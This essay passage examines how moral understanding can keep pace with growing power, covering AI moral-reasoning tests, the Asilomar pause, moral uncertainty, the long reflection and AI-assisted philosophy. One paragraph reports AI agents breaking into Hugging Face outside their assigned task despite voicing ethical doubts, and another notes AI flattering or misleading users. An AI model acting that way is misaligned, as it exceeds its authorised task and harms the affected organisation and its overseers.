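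Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' schemes contained many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. When they rewrote the philosophers' criteria that broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. They conclude that models reason about morality much better than people had thought. This is plausible, but another AI model did the marking, and a long list can include a consideration without giving it the right weight. The marker may also have been generous, since even a very small model covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points.

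### Competence or imitation?

A model that has read thousands of explanations of why slavery is wrong can produce another without necessarily understanding it. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). According to UAB, one co-author's university, they think evidence of competence is needed before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as who receives an organ transplant.

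*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other problems with testing models' moral judgement. Moral judgement depends on many considerations at once, so a model's right answer may have little to do with the consideration the researcher meant to test. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral points of view, and may have no settled view of their own.

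One way to detect imitation is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. This suggests that the models are imitating moral reasoning, but philosophers' verdicts also change with the order of the questions, and we don't usually conclude that philosophers lack moral understanding. Emler's conservative students could also imitate moral reasoning they did not share.

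*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises tests that mainly check whether a model agrees with human judgements. Such tests might also penalise a model that understood morality better than its examiners do. If researchers in 1700 had given the highest marks for matching public opinion, a model that condemned slavery would have lost marks.

None of these tests shows whether a model would act on what it can recognise. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some also questioned whether it was ethical, but their doubts rarely stopped them.

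## Slowing the growth of power or speeding moral understanding

People can't count on greater intelligence to bring better conduct, so they may have to deal deliberately with the gap between power and moral understanding. They can slow the growth of power or steer it towards protection. They can keep their mistakes reversible, allow for the chance that their moral views are wrong, or postpone the biggest decisions. They can also try to speed up moral inquiry, perhaps with AI's help.

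### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genes from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, they recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared infections did not appear.

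Asilomar is probably the best example of successful restraint, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public money, and hardly any companies yet stood to profit. The researchers would also have been the first to fall ill if an experiment had gone wrong.

The organisers left most ethical questions off the agenda, including biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and concentrated on laboratory safety. The pause therefore gained time for foresight more than for moral understanding. A similar pause would have helped the pesticide director who had no toxicology report, but not the director who thought foreigners didn't matter.

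A pause becomes much harder to keep as more people acquire the power it restricts. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 99 per cent chance of honouring the pause. With ten laboratories, the chance that all comply is about 90 per cent. With a thousand, it is about 0.004 per cent. A law or a funding agency can improve the odds by binding many laboratories at once, but one laboratory's defection may also lead others to abandon the pause.

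Delaying a technology can also harm people. In the 1970s doctors used a hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of corpses to treat some children who were not growing. Some of the extract was contaminated, and several of the children later died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. Doctors got a safe substitute, made with recombinant DNA, in 1985. The seven-month pause in recombinant DNA research probably made little difference to that date, but a ten-year ban would have delayed it.

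### Building the protection first

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he called differential technological development. Suppose a cheap way to make a plague arrives in ten years and a good defence against it in fifteen, and that each year between the two carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe in those five years is about 5 per cent. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, and humanity still ends up with the same technologies.

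A foundation, or anyone else with money, can fund better vaccines without permission or a treaty. A pause in developing a dangerous technology requires the agreement of nearly everyone who could break it.

The main difficulty is telling protective research from dangerous research. Studying how a virus spreads helps people who design vaccines, but it may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extends Bostrom's idea to knowledge in general and favours social science, philosophy and better institutions over most new technology. It finds mixed effects even in these areas. Better forecasting, for example, would help governments respond to new dangers, but it would also speed up technology, and armies could use it too.

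The essay also warns against slowing down selectively. If only careful people stop to think, they will have less influence over what happens. But the essay doesn't rule out a country slowing down first. It suggests that the United States sets the pace in military technology, so if it slowed down, its rivals would feel less pressure to keep up.

Slowing economic growth as a whole might give societies more time to learn from experience before they develop powerful technology. The essay imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they came close to building a general artificial intelligence. Their institutions and beliefs would also have improved quickly, but they would have lacked the centuries of experience that later societies gained. On the other hand, growth tends to bring trade, education and democracy, and a slump might cause a war that speeds up weapons research.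 The essay rightly says that even if a richer world is wiser, faster growth isn't necessarily better, because what matters is how much wisdom people gain for each increase in power.

The medieval example assumes that people grow wiser given more time. But if Buchanan and Powell are right that moral concern widens when people feel safe, then slowing the growth that makes them safe could slow moral progress too. It seems better to slow particular dangerous technologies than to slow everything.

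### Staying able to change course

People who expect to be wrong about something can prepare to correct the mistake before they know what it is. Williams recommends this because ending any moral catastrophe requires society first to recognise the wrong and then to be able to stop.

Stopping a practice that turns out to be wrong usually costs money. If Americans decided that killing animals for food was wrong, about half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and farmers would have to replace feed crops with vegetables. When the victims of a practice are people, they would also be owed compensation. Williams therefore thinks societies should save for moral emergencies, just as they stockpile supplies for military ones. He also wants them to build things that are easy to alter. Many American towns are so spread out that almost nobody can live there without a car. If people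 found a strong moral reason to give up private cars, they would have to rebuild those towns almost completely.

Williams is most worried about laws. In 1861 Congress tried to keep the slave states in the Union by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments from changing this. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to it. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the states instead ratified an amendment abolishing slavery. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the Corwin Amendment, because they might have been wrong.

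The Corwin Amendment would have been an attempt at lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change a set of values or institutions, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. The original Constitution contained a milder attempt. It stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause before then. The protection did great harm, but it expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could.

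Williams recommends writing an expiry date of this kind, known as a sunset clause, into ordinary laws, so that they lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them. He contrasts this with Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol outright instead of giving Congress the power to regulate it, so later legislators who had seen the results still needed a supermajority to end the ban.

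When laws are easy to change, people can also reverse the good ones. If the abolition of slavery had needed renewal every twenty years, supporters of abolition would have had to win the argument again in 1885 and 1905, when white Southerners were working to keep black citizens from voting. Legislators often entrench a right because they expect a future majority to be tempted to ignore it. A sensible compromise is to entrench the rules that help people notice and correct mistakes, such as free elections and the right to protest, and leave most other policies open to change, though someone still has to decide which rules to entrench.

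Saving also has a drawback, because money kept for an unknown moral emergency can't relieve a known one. Flexibility can't undo permanent harm either. Even if the director withdraws her pesticide in a year, she can't bring back the villagers it has killed by then.

### Acting on uncertain moral views

Meanwhile, the director has to decide what to do about the compound that will leave the soil barren in eighty years. Suppose she knows all the facts but is unsure whether people have duties to those not yet born. One well-known rule tells her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, a theory's choiceworthiness score being how strongly it favours or opposes an act. She multiplies each theory's score for the act by her credence in the theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true, and adds up the results:

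expected choiceworthiness of an act = sum of (credence in each theory × that theory's score for the act)

She has 90 per cent credence that only people now alive matter, in which case selling the compound is worth +10 because it saves harvests. She has 10 per cent credence that later people matter equally, in which case it is worth −200. The result is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11

Not selling scores 0 on both theories, so under the rule she should not sell, even though she thinks selling would very likely be good. Selling would score higher only if her credence in the second theory fell below about 4.8 per cent. The same reasoning applies to a host who thinks there is a small chance that a white powder is cyanide.

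Elizabeth Harman denies both that false moral beliefs excuse wrongdoing and that a person's moral uncertainty affects what she ought to do. On her view, if later people matter, the sale is wrong however confident the director is that they don't. Harman may be right about the sale, but her view doesn't tell the director how to decide.

A more practical problem is that the −200 makes sense only if both theories measure value in the same units, and neither theory provides a way to convert between them. If the second theory's score were −20, the total would be 9 − 2, or +7, and the director should sell. Some philosophers suggest rescaling the theories so that each one's scores vary by the same amount across the available options. But when there are only two options, as here, this makes the difference between them equally large on every theory. The director would then follow whichever theory had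 more than half her credence, and the rule would no longer take account of how much is at stake, which was its purpose.

Very small credences also cause trouble. Suppose the director gives one chance in a million to a theory on which selling the compound scores minus a billion. That theory alone contributes −1,000 to the total and outweighs everything else she believes. Anyone could control her decisions by inventing a theory with large enough numbers. She could ignore theories below some threshold, such as 1 per cent. But if she faced a hundred independent moral worries, each with a 0.9 per cent chance of being right, she would ignore them all, even though there would be about a 60 per cent chance that at least one was right.

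The rule is more useful when one option is fairly easy and clearly safer, as giving up meat may be for someone who thinks animals might matter. Williams points out that many questions, such as whether to fight foreign wars, offer no such option. Guarding against one possible wrong also leaves fewer resources for guarding against others, and people can't hedge against a wrong that no one has thought of. Williams objects to a society doing as little as possible, even to the point of letting itself die out, because it would fail in any duty to improve the world and its children would be as ignorant as their parents.

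### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should think for a very long time before making choices it can't undo, such as how to settle other star systems. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level, then enter what Ord and MacAskill call the long reflection, and act on a large scale only afterwards. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which describes a civilisation that "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value" for perhaps tens of thousands of years. Others have suggested anything from a few centuries to a million years.

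The best case for waiting doesn't depend on any of these figures. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post defending the idea, argues that present-day humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, so it makes sense to wait for better ones before making decisions that will last for billions of years. This would answer the worry that a new power may arrive faster than people can change their moral views.

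The economist Robin Hanson thinks the proposal is dangerous. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that most irreversible change comes from many people making small choices that influence one another, rather than from a few big decisions. Within a few decades, the results become too difficult to undo. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would have to control far more of life than it would just to prevent nuclear war.

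Hanson also expects such a regime to change the people living under it. They would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Over the centuries, everybody could also learn to think alike. A period meant to keep humanity's options open could therefore produce lock-in.

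Defenders can reply that only irreversible choices need to wait. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on how much people will sacrifice to undo a choice, and that if they will sacrifice anything, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible. He is right that no sharp line separates reversible choices from irreversible ones. But governments already treat some decisions as much harder to reverse than others, and Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A treaty against claiming other star systems would interfere with ordinary life much less than the regime he describes.

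### What a delay has to be worth

Suppose that if humanity acts now, there is a 20 per cent chance of a moral error that destroys half the value of the future, and that a delay would reduce this chance to 10 per cent. The delay would cut the expected loss from 10 per cent of the future's value (0.2 × 0.5) to 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5). It is therefore worthwhile only if it loses less than 5 per cent of the future's value in other ways.

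Bostrom has argued that a delay in settling space matters little compared with a future lasting billions of years. On his utilitarian reckoning, reducing the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. But a civilisation may not survive the wait. If humanity faced a one in ten thousand risk of extinction each year, and settling other worlds would remove that risk, a delay of about 540 years would carry roughly a 5 percent chance of extinction. Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes much lower, at roughly one in ten thousand per century. At that rate, it would take about 54,000 years to reach the same chance of extinction, but a million years of reflection would be more likely than not to end in extinction. A few centuries of reflection are therefore much easier to defend than a million years, unless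 people also learn to deflect asteroids and survive eruptions.

Hanson's worry can be added to the same calculation. If the regime had a one in ten chance of never ending, and a permanently static world also lost half the value of the future, that risk alone would reduce the future's expected value by 5 per cent and cancel the gain.

People alive during the delay may see its harms quite differently. Williams cites Bostrom's remark that a year's delay in curing old age would lead to more deaths than there are people in Canada. A long reflection could let medical research continue, but Jonas thought stopping ageing was exactly the kind of step people should not take without more wisdom.

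All these sums depend on the assumption that reflection would halve the chance of error, and nobody knows whether it would. Values can also drift at random, so time helps only if people use it to notice mistakes. Whether they do depends on how they conduct the inquiry.

### Moral inquiry as an urgent priority

Williams argues that a society shouldn't put off moral philosophy until its urgent problems are under control, as most people think it can. He reasons that wars to end slavery or stop the Holocaust were worth fighting, so if our own society is probably committing a wrong on a similar scale, finding out what it is could justify similar sacrifices.

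The catastrophes Williams has in mind are wrongs with roughly a million victims a year, or something morally comparable. His illustrative figures imply an expected 0.75 such catastrophes, so ending them one year sooner would spare an expected 750,000 people.

Williams doesn't think philosophers could do this alone. Suppose it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily. Before people can act on this, somebody has to discover that dolphins are self-aware and that certain nets kill them, and somebody has to design a better net. These people need to talk to one another, and then their conclusions have to reach the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them. He fears this last step often fails, since many voters and legislators reject even scientific findings that nearly all experts accept.

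He is willing to consider sacrifices such as lower living standards, less privacy so that researchers can collect more data about people, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children. He would also consider a medical system that puts keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the old or relieving the suffering of the dying. He recommends these only if there is reason to think they would work, and he admits that some might turn out to be wrongs that need to be reversed.

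That is a serious problem, because neglect of the dying could well be the next moral catastrophe. If Anderson is right that powerful people learn about their errors from those they harm, giving the old and the less talented less of a say might also slow moral progress. Williams makes a strong case that faster moral progress would be valuable, but he leaves open how far money and effort can speed it up. The safest investments are probably those that would be worthwhile anyway, such as the institutions Kitcher proposes for seeking out complaints.

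### Using AI to do moral philosophy

Some philosophers hope that AI could provide far more moral inquiry than people can. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest article for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that can discover the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophy needs few experiments, so it might advance quickly once AI can do it well. Humans also seem to know some philosophical truths, even though evolution never selected for philosophical ability.

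Nobody can check most philosophical answers, but people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. One proposal uses this ability to train AI systems. Human philosophers would grade the systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached, and developers would train them to score higher. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

This works only if each generation can judge work that is somewhat better than its own. Errors may also build up. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 60 per cent. Forethought has discussed the danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

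Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very intelligent systems that reason in different ways. For example, some would give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. Researchers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put moral questions to the ones that did best. The plan is ingenious, but a system could be excellent at forecasting and still start from bad moral intuitions, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. If ethics depends on the right starting points, success at mathematics is little evidence of good moral judgment.

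*AI philosophy competition* announces a contest for essays produced with AI, with entries due by 31 October 2026 and judges including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The results will provide some evidence on whether AI can write philosophy that impresses philosophers, but even a good result would not show that it can find moral truths.

### Dai's worry that philosophy will lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks AI may widen the gap between power and understanding. Developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with quick, easily obtained feedback. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can test a theory of justice that way. Dai therefore expects AI to improve faster at science, programming and persuasion than at philosophy or long-term strategy.

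*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with drawing hands, which early image generators did badly. Anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, and developers can always photograph more hands, so that problem was fairly easy to solve. Philosophy has little good training material and plenty of bad material, and people often can't tell them apart.

Dai also fears that AI could slow philosophy down. A system that is better at sounding convincing than at being right would persuade people of bad ideas, or flatter them about their own. It might also give different users different answers, so that powerful people hear what suits them. If AI also produced new technologies quickly, people would face many urgent moral questions at once and be tempted to let it answer them.

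Dai acknowledges that AI might instead speed up philosophy more than technology, because scientists often have to wait for experiments and philosophers mostly don't. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether AI becomes good at philosophy at all. The finding that newer language models analyse moral dilemmas better than older ones counts somewhat against Dai, but another AI model graded the analyses, and he distrusts that kind of feedback.

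Dai would pause AI development now and use the time to work out how to make AI philosophically competent. Others think a pause would do much more good later, once AI is capable enough to help with the moral questions. Dai replies that there can be more than one pause, and that the first would make the next easier to arrange. He may be right, but a first pause that failed or proved very costly could instead make people unwilling to try again. In *Wei Dai’s Shortform* he says that some of the problems probably need a pause of several decades, whereas the Asilomar pause lasted seven months under much easier conditions.

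A more modest use of AI would avoid some of these dangers. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* argues that AI should help people orient themselves in their own thinking rather than philosophise for them. The director could ask it for the strongest objections to her sale, or for anyone she had overlooked. She would then be more likely to gain the moral understanding she would need for the next compound, as well as a verdict on this one.

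### When people and AI learn from each other

Even this modest use carries a risk if AI systems learn their views from the people they advise. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the problem, in which an AI and a group of users estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user collects her own evidence and reports her belief to the AI, which combines all the beliefs and broadcasts the result. She treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it includes her own belief. Because she counts the same evidence twice, she becomes too confident, and she passes that confidence back to the AI in the next round.

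Whether the group ends up at the truth depends on how much everyone trusts everyone else:

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product is greater than 1, the group never settles on the truth, because confidence grows too fast for new evidence to make any difference. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give others' views less weight in a larger group, so the condition isn't automatically met when an AI has millions of users.

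They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one extreme. But every participant was the same model, told to trust the authority, so the convergence may be weak evidence of how real people behave.

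The evidence from real users is more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the heaviest users, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

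Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Less variety is also not always bad, since a society that stops defending slavery has fewer moral opinions than before. It matters whether people drop an opinion because they have found something wrong with it or because chatbots keep repeating the alternative. The researchers suggest an experiment that could help distinguish these two causes, in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

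If the feedback is real, it weakens one of the few tests people have for moral discovery, which is whether those who reason independently reach the same conclusion. If ten towns all consult the same AI about whom to imprison, their verdicts are closer to one judgment than to ten independent ones. People could preserve some independence by writing down their own verdict before they ask an AI, or by consulting systems from different developers, although developers train many of them on much the same text.
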